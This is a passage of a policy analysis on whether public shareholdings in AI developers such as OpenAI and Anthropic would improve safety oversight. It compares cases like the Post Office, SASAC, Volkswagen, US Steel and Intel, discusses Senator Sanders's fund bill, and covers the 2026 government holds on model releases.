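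RBS also had a scandal similar to the Post Office's. Between 2008 and 2013, while taxpayers owned most of the bank, a unit that was supposed to help struggling small businesses treated many of them badly. UKFI did not prevent this. The Financial Conduct Authority investigated but concluded in 2018 that it had no power to punish RBS, because most of this lending was unregulated. In both scandals, the owner's neglect mattered so much because no regulator had the authority to deal with the problem. The banks' other activities had a regulator with its own legal powers, and private shareholders and stock-exchange rules forced the banks to disclose more than the Post Office did.

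### SASAC and the Communist Party

China's central government gave most of its industrial companies to a single owner in 2003, the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC). SASAC oversees about 100 corporate groups, including China Telecom and the oil company CNPC. It sets their targets, arranges mergers between them and influences their executives' pay.

The Communist Party's personnel department, not SASAC, selects the heads of roughly 50 of the largest groups, who hold the rank of vice-minister. The department can move them to a competitor, to a provincial government or to SASAC itself. In March 2013 Jiang Jiemin went from running CNPC to running SASAC, which was supposed to supervise CNPC. The Party removed him six months later in a corruption investigation, and a court sentenced him to 16 years in prison.

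A Chinese agency cannot normally give orders to a body of equal or higher rank, which makes regulation harder. The National Energy Administration, for example, ranks no higher than the biggest energy companies, and a provincial environment department ranks below them. This helps explain how such companies could evade environmental rules, as Eaton and Kostka found. A regulator that wants to act may need support from someone more senior.

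In November 2005, for example, an explosion at a chemical plant in Jilin owned by CNPC's listed subsidiary killed eight people and poisoned a river that supplied drinking water to Harbin, a city of several million. Xie Zhenhua, the head of the national environmental agency, lost his job for underestimating the spill, while CNPC's chief executive kept his. The Party did discipline one of the chief executive's deputies, and the plant's manager was removed.

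A regulator of higher rank may also struggle if another ministry takes the company's side. In 2011 China's planning agency announced that it was investigating China Telecom and its competitor China Unicom for abusing their power over broadband. A newspaper belonging to the telecoms ministry attacked the claims. The companies promised to improve their service and cut prices, and the agency never announced a fine. Ten years later China's competition regulator fined Alibaba, a private company, 18.2 billion yuan. The contrast suggests favouritism but doesn't prove it, because the two cases involved different conduct and took place in different political circumstances.

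The Party's control over careers can also make companies safer when its leaders want that. After a gas-well blowout killed 243 people near Chongqing in December 2003, CNPC's head, Ma Fucai, resigned. Since 2019, environmental inspectors backed by the Party leadership have examined SASAC's companies directly. But the inspectors' authority depends on leaders who also want the companies to grow. SASAC told its companies in 2024 to speed up their work on AI.

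### Which failure would an AI fund meet?

SASAC's main problem is interference, because the people who own the companies also control the careers of executives and regulators. UKGI's main problem at the Post Office was neglect. Temasek has avoided the worst of both, but in a country where one party has governed since independence and ministers rarely need to fight publicly over a company. Another government could therefore copy its constitution without getting the same results.

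A fund with a passive 5% stake in OpenAI would be much more likely to neglect the company than to interfere in it. It would have no director on the board, and if the terms resembled Intel's, it would have no special right to information. UKGI had a seat on the board of a company the state owned outright, and still accepted what the executives told it. Some witnesses at the Horizon inquiry suggested replacing UKGI's director with an observer or a senior civil servant. UKGI doubted this would have made much difference, and it is probably right, because the director's failure to ask hard questions mattered more than any lack of access. An AI fund would need people who could judge a developer's safety tests, and financial institutions rarely employ such people.

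A small shareholder's neglect does little harm if someone else is overseeing the company. It becomes dangerous if ministers cite the public's shares as proof that the government is overseeing the developers, or cite the fund's independence as a reason not to intervene, as Davey did with the Post Office's. The US has no regulator for frontier AI with the legal powers that Britain's financial regulators had over NatWest, so the gap in oversight would be more like the one around Horizon.

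A holding company would also do little about interference from the White House, which doesn't need shares to pressure a developer or to relax its demands on one. A president who treats the share price as a measure of his own success could still follow it. The holding company would at least take the shares away from officials who decide on export licences and model releases, and legislators could strengthen that separation by making the company publish every contact it has with those officials.

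Unlike all three bodies, the commission in Senator Sanders's bill would be an owner required to judge whether a company's decisions were harmful. Temasek can leave train safety to the LTA, and UKGI now leaves Post Office policy to a government department. The commission's seven members would have votes, board seats and a legal duty to ask the kind of questions UKGI did not ask. They would therefore be less likely to neglect a developer but more likely to interfere with it, for good reasons or political ones.

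## Would public equity in AI developers strengthen safety oversight?

Supporters of public ownership want the government to intervene when a developer is about to do something dangerous. When Senator Bernie Sanders introduced his bill, he argued that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", according to his office. Shares would provide that ability only if they carried enough votes to choose directors. The US government also held back models from OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2026 without owning shares in either company. A passive 5% stake would therefore add almost nothing to safety oversight. A stake large enough to fill board seats could let the government see inside the company before a model is ready for release, though Congress could require most of the same access by law.

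A developer can also share its wealth without giving the government any say. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund that the company would own, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The safety case for a government stake therefore has to rest on the votes and information the stake would provide rather than the dividends.

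### Can shareholders stop a release?

Shareholders rarely vote on a company's products. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts the board in charge of the business. Boards leave most product decisions to executives. A government shareholder that wanted to stop a release would therefore have to act through the directors it helped elect.

The table shows what a shareholder in a Delaware company can usually do when every share has one vote.

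| Share of the votes | Main powers | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Inspect core board records for a proper purpose; sue directors on the company's behalf | No |
| 10% | The same, with more influence in close votes | No |
| 50% | Also block mergers and charter changes; usually win board elections, because other shareholders rarely all vote | Only through the directors it elects |

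Someone with a single share has most of the powers in the first row. A government that promises to vote with the board, as the US government did at Intel, gives up much of its influence.

Public shareholders with small stakes have used their rights as shareholders to make a company take safety more seriously. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, pension funds for public employees in New York and Colorado sued Boeing's directors for failing to monitor safety. In a 2021 settlement, the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience. This is a good precedent for a small public stake, but the lawsuit came after the deaths, and a panel still blew out of another 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

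A minority shareholder can also block a change that needs more than a simple majority. In 2015 France spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20%, according to R Street, a free-market think tank. It then defeated a resolution to keep one vote per share, so a new law gave double votes to long-term shareholders such as the state. R Street presents this as a warning about political control. The case also supports Sanders's view that votes can be powerful, though France used its votes to protect its own influence.

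When founders' shares carry extra votes, a government's share of the votes can be much smaller than its share of the company. If founders own 10% of a company in shares with ten votes each, and all other shares have one vote each, the founders have 53% of the votes. A government that bought 5% of the company in ordinary shares would have less than 3% of the votes, and one that bought half the company would have only 26%.

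Sanders's bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would give the fund half the votes in a company, regardless of how the founders had divided votes among share classes. The company would issue new shares until the fund held half of every class. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100.

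The same rule would weaken a trust that Anthropic created to keep investors' interests from overriding its mission. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, and the trust can elect a majority of its directors through a special class of shares. If the fund received half of that class, every disagreement between the fund and the trust would end in a tie.

Half the seats on a company's board might not be enough for the government to stop a model's release. Sanders promised the government "an equal representation on each company's board" in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. Public directors could block a release with a tied vote if executives needed the board's approval, but a tie would let the release go ahead if executives didn't need it. Sanders's bill doesn't require boards to approve releases, so the result would depend on each company's own rules.

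### What could a public director learn, and whom could she tell?

A board seat would be most useful before a model is released. An outside regulator usually sees a model when the developer is ready to show it. A director can ask months earlier how the company protects a model it is still training, what its staff already use the model for, or why a safety researcher resigned. Delaware law gives directors broad access to company records for purposes related to their work. Directors still have to ask, which the government's director at the Post Office failed to do.

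A government-appointed director who finds a danger may not be free to report it to a safety regulator. She owes loyalty to the company and all its shareholders, whoever appointed her, and that includes keeping the company's information confidential. Delaware courts have let directors share such information with the investor that appointed them when everyone understood that they represented that investor. She could therefore probably brief the public fund that appointed her, but this permission may not extend to a regulator in another department, which is a separate body and might use the information against the company.

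A 2016 federal law protects people who confidentially give officials a trade secret in order to report a suspected violation of law. It would help a public director who discovered that her company had lied to the government, but not one who discovered that a model was dangerous if the company had broken no law. Few federal laws prohibit building or releasing a dangerous model.

Sanders's bill doesn't solve this problem. It requires the commission to report each year on what its representatives have done, but it bars the report from revealing a company's material non-public information, and no clause lets a representative pass such information to a regulator. Congress could easily add such a clause, but it could just as easily require developers to give the information to the regulator directly, which would work whether or not the government owned shares.

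### Would a public owner accept less profit?

Private investors expect a return, while a government could accept a smaller one in exchange for a safer model. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders take this idea furthest in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), which proposes that the government take over the two companies if they fail financially. Model development would move to something like the national laboratories, under congressional oversight, and data centres would operate like public utilities. The government could then limit training based on the costs and benefits to the public, instead of racing to impress investors.

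Their plan depends on investors losing faith in the companies, which has not happened. By October 2026, some were considering a valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, and others $2 trillion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge Contrasts With Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Price* (2026). Full government ownership would remove private shareholders who object to a costly delay, but it would not guarantee caution. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, neglected its ash ponds.

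A government that owned part of a developer would share ownership with investors who wanted profits, but the law gives directors some freedom to put other goals first. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware law protects directors who strike that balance in an informed and disinterested way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in a 2025 working paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, that even ordinary boards have "considerable latitude in practice" to consider things besides immediate profit.

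Shareholders with at least 2% of a public-benefit company like OpenAI can sue its directors for failing to balance the public's interests with those of shareholders. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. A government with 5% of OpenAI could therefore sue the directors for ignoring the public, unless it had signed that right away. It would probably lose unless the directors had behaved outrageously, because the same law protects reasonable decisions.

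Directors of either company could already delay a dangerous model even if that reduced profits. They have more to fear from competitors and from losing investors' funding than from a lawsuit. Sanders's bill would remove the legal risk anyway. The fund's representatives could put its goals ahead of the company's finances, and nobody could sue them or the board for advancing those goals.

The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy group, objects that this protection would excuse what courts might otherwise treat as a breach of directors' duties. The protection makes sense for a director who votes to delay a risky model, but it would also cover one who hurried the model to market to save jobs. This is because the bill doesn't rank its five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

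### Does the state care about harms that private owners ignore?

Shareholders can lose no more than their investment in a disaster, so a government that represents the victims should want more caution than private owners do.

Suppose delaying a model would cost its owners $10 billion and prevent $12 billion of expected harm, of which the developer would have to pay only $1 billion. Private owners would release the model, because they would rather risk $1 billion than lose $10 billion. A government that cared about all the harm would delay it. The delay would cost the government $500 million with a 5% stake or $5 billion with a 50% stake, both less than the $12 billion of harm prevented.

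However, the government would make the same choice if it owned nothing, since its citizens would suffer the harm regardless. Buying shares makes delay more expensive for the government and gives it no new reason for caution. Shares help only if they give the government a new power to delay the model.

Bostrom's proposal would let private developers build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, and encourage people and governments around the world to buy their shares. The US government could still use its legal powers to forbid an unsafe product or stop work on more advanced models until a company met its safety standards. Shares might carry one, ten or 1,000 votes each. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes.

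Bostrom also expects shareholders to care about more than money, because such powerful technology would change their lives. But people who might die in an AI disaster have a reason to oppose one whether or not they own shares. Bostrom offers his model tentatively, and it would also require governments to promise not to nationalise the developers or impose confiscatory taxes on them, which is hard to reconcile with Sanders's bill.

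### Would ownership teach officials about AI?

A government that ran its own AI laboratory would employ people who understood the technology, and some could later work for a regulator. This is one of the better reasons to consider Schneier and Sanders's plan. But they would pay staff on civil-service terms and accept that some would leave, so the laboratory might lose many of the researchers who made it valuable.

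Owning shares doesn't by itself give a government the technical knowledge that safety oversight requires, and the commission in Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would struggle to hire people who have it. The bill caps staff pay at a federal rate of a little over $180,000 a year, a small fraction of what developers pay leading researchers. An official summary says one commissioner will have expertise in AI safety, but the bill itself requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, so a former product manager could qualify.

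The government has not needed to own shares in AI developers to test their models, and testing teaches officials more directly than ownership would. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had carried out 40 evaluations by May 2026, including tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to SenX AI (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to submit their models too.

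### How Washington held back two developers' models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company disputed the order but believed it had to comply.

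Executives at Amazon and reviewers at the National Security Agency raised concerns that users might get around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so a shareholder helped alert the government. But Amazon also sells access to the models through its cloud service and could have found the problem as a distributor.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after they began. Anthropic had added more safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

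Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. Lutnick also called Sam Altman to warn him not to release the model publicly without approval, according to sources cited by Tom's Hardware. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited the model to around 20 government-approved organisations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it, and the administration cleared it in time for a public launch on 9 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

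These episodes are the strongest evidence that a government doesn't need shares to slow AI down. The government acted within days on two competing companies, one of which had objected. A public fund with 5% of each company could not have done the same.

The government's methods had serious weaknesses, though. Export controls apply to foreigners, so a developer that could check nationality might have kept selling a dangerous model to Americans. OpenAI described its delay as voluntary, and another company might have refused. The public has seen little of what the tests found, so it is hard to judge whether the delays prevented any harm. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a standard that could cover almost anything the administration wanted.

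A law could fix these weaknesses, but owning shares would not. Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in a statute and based on technical facts. Such a law could apply to every developer, require officials to give reasons and let companies appeal.

### What would shares add to testers and auditors?

A government can test a model before its release, and owning shares in the developer would add little to the test itself. Shares could help ensure that the developer kept cooperating. Companies can still refuse the early access of up to 30 days that President Trump's June order asks for. Government-appointed directors could insist on cooperation if they held a majority on the board, while a 5% shareholder could only ask for it.

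A company that chooses its outside auditor can replace one it finds too critical. In September 2026 several technology companies signed an agreement at the White House on policing their own AI. It encourages them to put internal controls on models during training, hire an independent auditor and appoint an independent committee to receive reports. Public directors on that committee could make it harder to replace a critical auditor, but a law could instead let the regulator choose the auditor.

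Evaluators embedded in a developer while it trains its models would usually learn more than directors. A board may meet only a few times a year, and its members depend heavily on what executives tell them. An evaluator can watch tests every day and, if the law allows, report directly to the regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every nuclear plant on this principle since the Three Mile Island accident.

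A board majority can dismiss the chief executive, which evaluators and auditors cannot do. It can also tie executives' pay to safety or give the safety team more computing power. Such control is the main thing a large stake would add to good regulation, because a regulator can forbid a release but usually can't make an unwilling management run the company carefully.

Governments have options between testing a model and owning its developer. They could license large training runs, require security clearances for key staff or demand a say in the choice of executives. Legislators who want the benefits of public directors could adopt these powers one at a time without giving the government a financial interest in the company.

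### What the government did with its veto over US Steel

A golden share may not solve the problem, because it gives a government little financial interest in a company but still lets it veto business decisions. The US government received a golden share in US Steel in June 2025 and invoked it within about three months, when the company planned to wind down an unprofitable plant in Granite City, Illinois. The company kept the plant going. R Street calls this "inappropriate pressure". In December, US Steel announced it would restart a blast furnace there to meet demand, so keeping the plant may have made more commercial sense than critics assumed.

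The veto worked quickly, but the government used it to protect jobs. In August 2025 an explosion at another US Steel plant, the Clairton coke works in Pennsylvania, killed two workers. None of the vetoes the company has disclosed would have let the government order repairs.

That November President Trump exempted Clairton and the country's other coke plants from stricter limits on toxic air pollution for two years. The exemption shows that a veto over a company does not necessarily make a government stricter about its hazards. It is not evidence that he favoured a company in which the government held a share, because it covered US Steel's competitors too.

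A golden share in an AI developer could be more useful if its terms were about safety. For example, it might let the government block any model that failed an agreed test. It would need only the company's consent, so the government could obtain it faster than Congress could pass a law. However, it would bind only the companies that granted one, so a start-up with a more dangerous model could ignore it. Officials could also threaten to use the veto to win concessions on something else.

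### Political control over what models tell people

Critics fear that a government with votes in an AI developer would use them to influence how the developer's models answer. R Street asks whether outputs and content policies would "bend to the whim of the executive branch". Huddleston and DeHaven worry that officials could restrict criticism of the government or gain access to people's private chatbot questions.

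The government can pressure AI developers without owning shares in them. According to Huddleston and DeHaven, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to change its product, although the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and found another supplier. This weakens the claim that ownership would create a new danger. The holds on Fable and GPT-5.6 also weaken the claim that ownership is necessary for safety.

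If the government held voting shares in an AI company, its pressure on that company would be harder to challenge. The Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. If the White House ordered OpenAI to change how its models described the president, the company could challenge the order in court. But a judge might see the same change as an ordinary business decision if government-appointed directors had persuaded the board to make it. The American Action Forum adds that other directors might go along with the government's representatives for fear of retaliation.

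Sanders's bill contains some protection against this. No more than four of the seven commissioners may belong to one party, and the commission must publish its votes every quarter. The president may dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the law protecting nuclear regulators uses the same wording, and Trump dismissed one in 2025 without giving him a reason. The published votes also would not show what a director asks for in a private call to the chief executive.

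A government that owns voting shares in an AI developer could use its votes to delay a dangerous model, but it could also use them to change the model's answers about an election. No share structure can guarantee that the government will use its votes only for safety.

### What evidence would show that a stake had improved safety?

A government stake would improve safety if it led a developer to take a precaution that a regulator without shares could not have secured. Serious accidents are too rare to show whether this happened, so researchers would have to study decisions. They could record how often public directors delayed a release after poor test results and how much the delays cost the public fund holding the shares. If the directors mostly voted on where to build data centres, the stake would look more like the US government's golden share in US Steel.

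Researchers could also compare how often developers with and without public directors followed testers' recommendations, before and after the government bought its shares. To check whether the regulator had become more lenient, they could ask outside experts to rate each model's risk from its test results, without telling them who made it. If the regulator held back equally risky models for less time when the government owned part of the developer, that would suggest that the stake had weakened oversight.

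Sanders's bill would allow an unusually good test of whether public equity improves safety oversight, because it covers only companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. Researchers could compare companies just above that threshold with those just below it, which should otherwise be similar. They would have to check for companies that kept their sales down to avoid the tax. Even a clear improvement in oversight at companies near the threshold would be weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, whose executives have far more money and political influence to use in resisting a public director.

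## Would state ownership make governments race harder and defend their own AI firms?

A government that owned part of an AI developer might press it to move faster, protect it from regulators at home, and use tariffs or diplomacy to win it business. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, though critics often treat them as one danger. US officials have clearly promoted Intel, which their government partly owns. There is less evidence that governments have shielded companies from regulators because of a stake in them, and none yet that ownership has made a government speed up AI. Governments also promote and shield companies they have no stake in.

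### Paying a company to beat its foreign rival

Economists have a standard explanation of why a government might help its own company beat a foreign one. James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed in 1985 that a country can sometimes gain by subsidising an exporter that has few rivals. The subsidised exporter sells more, and its foreign rival expects lower prices and cuts back. Some of the rival's profit then moves to the exporter's country, and this gain can exceed the cost of the subsidy.

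Suppose one American and one Chinese developer sell the same AI service to customers in other countries. The price is $12 above unit cost, minus $1 for every billion units the two companies sell in total. Without subsidies, each sells 4 billion units at $4 above cost and earns $16 billion. If the US government pays its developer $3 a unit, the American company sells 6 billion units, the Chinese company sells 3 billion, and the price falls to $3 above cost. After subtracting the subsidy, the United States earns $18 billion and China earns $9 billion.

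China has the same reason to subsidise its developer. If both governments do so, each company sells 5 billion units at $2 above cost, and each country gains only $10 billion. Both would be better off if neither paid, but if one government stopped alone, its country's gain would fall to $9 billion. Customers abroad benefit from the lower price.

A weaker safety rule can have the same effect as a subsidy. Suppose a government can save its developer $3 a unit by dropping a safety test, and each untested unit causes $2 of expected harm in each country. The table shows both versions of the race.

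| Which government helps its developer | Gains with subsidies (US, China) | Gains with weaker safety rules (US, China) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $16bn, $16bn | $16bn, $16bn |
| Only the US | $18bn, $9bn | $24bn, −$3bn |
| Only China | $9bn, $18bn | −$3bn, $24bn |
| Both | $10bn, $10bn | $5bn, $5bn |

Each government again does better by dropping the test, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop it and end up worse off than with subsidies, because each country also suffers harm from the other's untested product.

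Neither race depends on public ownership. In Brander and Spencer's model, the government wants its country to earn more, regardless of who in the country owns the company. A 5% stake would hardly change its decision about a subsidy. In the example, an $18 billion subsidy raises the American company's profit by $20 billion, which earns the government another $1 billion on its shares. Dropping the safety test earns it the same amount but costs the Treasury nothing up front. A government that cares mainly about its own finances therefore has more reason to relax safety rules than to pay subsidies.

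However, this theory depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that if companies compete by setting prices instead of quantities, a government may do better by taxing its exporter than by subsidising it. AI developers compete on price but also by building data centres years in advance, so it is unclear which case applies. The theory also assumes there are large profits to capture, but OpenAI is still losing money. A government that wants better AI for its armed forces might race even if nobody expected a profit.

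### A fund with shares in every laboratory

Sam Altman's plan would give a public fund shares in all the leading American developers, which might make the government less keen on a race between them. When OpenAI takes customers from Anthropic, an investor who holds shares only in OpenAI gains, but one with equal stakes in both gains on one and loses on the other.

Suppose two American developers are worth $100 billion each. Rushing out its next model costs a developer $10 billion and takes $30 billion of value from the other. If only one rushes, it becomes worth $120 billion and its rival $70 billion. If both rush, each is worth $90 billion. When only one rushes, someone who owns 5% of just that company gains $1 billion, but a fund that owns 5% of both loses $500 million. The fund loses $1 billion if both rush, so it would prefer a slower pace.

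The fund's preference affects the companies only if their managers act on it. In this example, rushing earns a manager's company $20 billion and costs its rival $30 billion, so she holds back only if she values a dollar of the rival's profit at 67 cents or more. In 2000, Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed a formula for estimating that value from shareholders' votes and stakes. It multiplies each large shareholder's votes in her company by its stake in the rival, then adds up the results. It does the same with their stakes in her company and divides the first total by the second.

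Suppose the fund holds 5% of the shares and votes in both companies, and the only other large shareholder in each has 20% and owns nothing in the rival. The manager then values a dollar of the rival's profit at

0.05² / (0.05² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.06,

or 6 cents, so she rushes. Under Senator Sanders's bill, the fund would own half of both companies, and the new shares would dilute the other shareholder to 10%. The value becomes

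0.50² / (0.50² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.96,

and she holds back. If the fund's stake is passive, it has no votes to count and the value is zero.

The fund's preference for a slower pace also would not extend to competition with Chinese developers, because the fund would own none of them. Suppose a Chinese rival would take $25 billion from the two American companies if both held back. Together they would then be worth $175 billion, compared with $180 billion if both rushed, so the fund would want them to rush.

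Evidence that common owners reduce competition comes mostly from industries unlike AI. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu studied US airlines, whose largest shareholders are often the same few asset managers. They estimated that common ownership raised fares by 3 to 7%. Investors might buy airline shares because they expect fares to rise, so the researchers also looked at the 2009 merger of two asset managers, BlackRock and Barclays Global Investors. The merger changed who owned the airlines for reasons that had little to do with particular routes.

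Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed this in 2022. The original measure of common ownership combines shareholdings with each airline's market share on a route, and they concluded that the market shares, not the shareholdings, produced the link with fares. They also objected to counting shareholders of bankrupt airlines as if they still had control. Azar and his colleagues have defended their findings, and economists still disagree. Even if common ownership did raise fares, shareholders might not be able to slow a research programme. Asset managers seldom tell executives to compete less. One suggested mechanism is that they approve pay packages that give executives less reason to compete hard, but a passive fund could not vote against a package that rewarded speed.

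### Volkswagen and its regulators

Volkswagen is a useful test of whether governments shield companies they partly own. The German state of Lower Saxony, where Volkswagen has its headquarters, owns about 12% of the company but has 20% of the votes. Major decisions need more than 80%, so the state can block them. It also appoints two of the 20 members of the supervisory board, usually its premier and another minister.

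The German government has defended these arrangements abroad. In 2007 the EU's highest court ruled that Germany's special Volkswagen law unlawfully restricted investment. Germany repealed parts of the law but kept the 80% rule, and won a second case over it in 2013. The federal government fought both cases although it owned no Volkswagen shares itself.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University found the first evidence, and California's regulator pursued it. The German state of Lower Saxony had two seats on Volkswagen's board, but these did not help it discover the fraud. Its premier,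 Stephan Weil, who held one of the seats, said he learned of it from the news.

Weil also let the company influence what he said about it. In October 2015, his office sent Volkswagen a draft of his state parliament speech about the scandal, and the company suggested changes. When a newspaper reported this in 2017, Weil said his staff had wanted to check facts and legal risks and that he had kept his criticism of the company.

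The Federal Motor Transport Authority, which approved Volkswagen's cars, belonged to the federal government, not Lower Saxony. Before 2015 it relied on laboratory tests and did not look for the illegal software, even though European Commission researchers had reported in 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road. But a European Parliament inquiry criticised regulators across the EU for the same failure. Italy later defended Fiat Chrysler, in which it owned no shares, when Germany accused the company of using similar software.

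After the emissions scandal broke, the German regulator ordered Volkswagen to recall 2.4 million cars but did not fine it. The European Commission began legal action against Germany in 2016 for not penalising the company. In 2018, prosecutors in Braunschweig, in Lower Saxony, fined Volkswagen €1 billion, which went to the state. As a 12% shareholder, Lower Saxony bore about €120 million of the penalty and came out roughly €880 million ahead, which shows that a government with a minority stake can profit from punishing its own company.

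Germany looks lenient compared with the United States, where Volkswagen had already agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, but it was similarly lenient toward companies it didn't own. Prosecutors in Stuttgart fined Daimler, the privately owned maker of Mercedes cars, €870 million in 2019, after the regulator had also ordered it to recall cars. In 2013 Chancellor Angela Merkel had delayed stricter EU limits on carbon dioxide from cars, a delay that mainly benefited Daimler and BMW. German officials seem to have been protecting an industry that employed hundreds of thousands of people, and those jobs probably mattered more than Lower Saxony's shares.

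### Finding customers for Intel

US officials began selling Intel's services at about the time they took a stake in it. In August 2025, a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, told Intel that a friendly administration could do a lot for it, such as helping it find customers. He also warned that refusing the deal would have consequences he could not predict. His remarks appear in court documents described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026).

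The administration seems to have given Intel this help. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, was in Washington seeking relief from a proposed 100% tariff on chips when Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urged him to have Intel make some of Apple's chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026). Nvidia and SpaceX also signed deals with Intel, reportedly under similar pressure. Apple had good commercial reasons to hesitate, since outside customers doubted Intel could reliably make chips in large numbers.

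In June 2026 Trump announced on social media that Apple would work with Intel. The post surprised Intel's executives, according to a source quoted in Goswami's *Intel, Apple were in talks for months about chip deal* (2026). Intel's shares rose about 10% that day (Chan, *Intel shares soar after Trump says it struck Apple chip deal*). The government owned some 433 million shares, so the president's post raised the value of its holding by roughly $5 billion. The holding peaked at $61.7 billion on 30 June but had fallen to $27.1 billion by 1 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026).

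This is good evidence that a government will use its other powers to win business for a company it partly owns, even when its stake is passive. Intel's lawyers count that as a benefit, arguing in a court filing quoted by the Los Angeles Times that the deal "aligns the U.S. government with Intel". They also deny a shareholder's claim that the board gave in to extortion, and a judge was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

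The Intel case is weaker evidence that owning the shares caused officials to promote the company. They lobbied Cook the same month they negotiated the stake, and Washington had wanted a strong American chipmaker since at least 2022. Officials may have taken the shares and found Intel customers for that same reason. Regulators also haven't clearly relaxed a safety rule for Intel since the government became a shareholder.

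OpenAI might hope for similar help. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, suggested in a podcast with a colleague that Altman wants investors to see the government as OpenAI's "chief salesperson" before the company lists its shares (Patterson and Mallaby, in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*). This is a guess about Altman's motives, but if officials steered buyers toward OpenAI, that would affect its competitors. Even if the government held equal stakes in every leading developer, officials could press foreign governments to buy American.

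### How a security rule became a source of income

The US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China because they could strengthen its armed forces. In August 2025 it began offering export licences for some of these chips in exchange for a share of the revenue. AP's *Trump administration vying to own a big stake in Intel* describes the arrangement, under which Nvidia and AMD would pay 15%. That December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, for a 25% share.

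The Constitution bans taxes on exports, and a 2018 law forbids the government to charge for export licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*. Trump therefore imposed a 25% tariff on imports in January 2026. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and those bound for China must first enter the United States for testing by an outside laboratory. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* reports that the tariff applies when they arrive and that chips that stay to support American industry are exempt. The rate was still 25% in early December 2026, above the 15 to 20% that Mint had estimated.

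KBS World's *Trump Imposes 25% Tariff on Imports of Some AI Chips* reports that Trump called the arrangement "a very good deal". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, alleges that Trump first asked for 50% of the profits and that the administration designed the tariff to get around the Constitution. Meeks is a political opponent of Trump, and he was summarizing private testimony by Nvidia's general counsel that the public has not seen.

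It is unclear whether the prospect of income made officials approve sales they would otherwise have refused. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to sell. If each sold for $25,000, the Treasury would collect about $5.5 billion. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company since January 2025. But the government approved only about a quarter of the chips companies asked to sell, so the income did not override every other concern.

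Very little of that money has arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in July that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached China (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, allowed some deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

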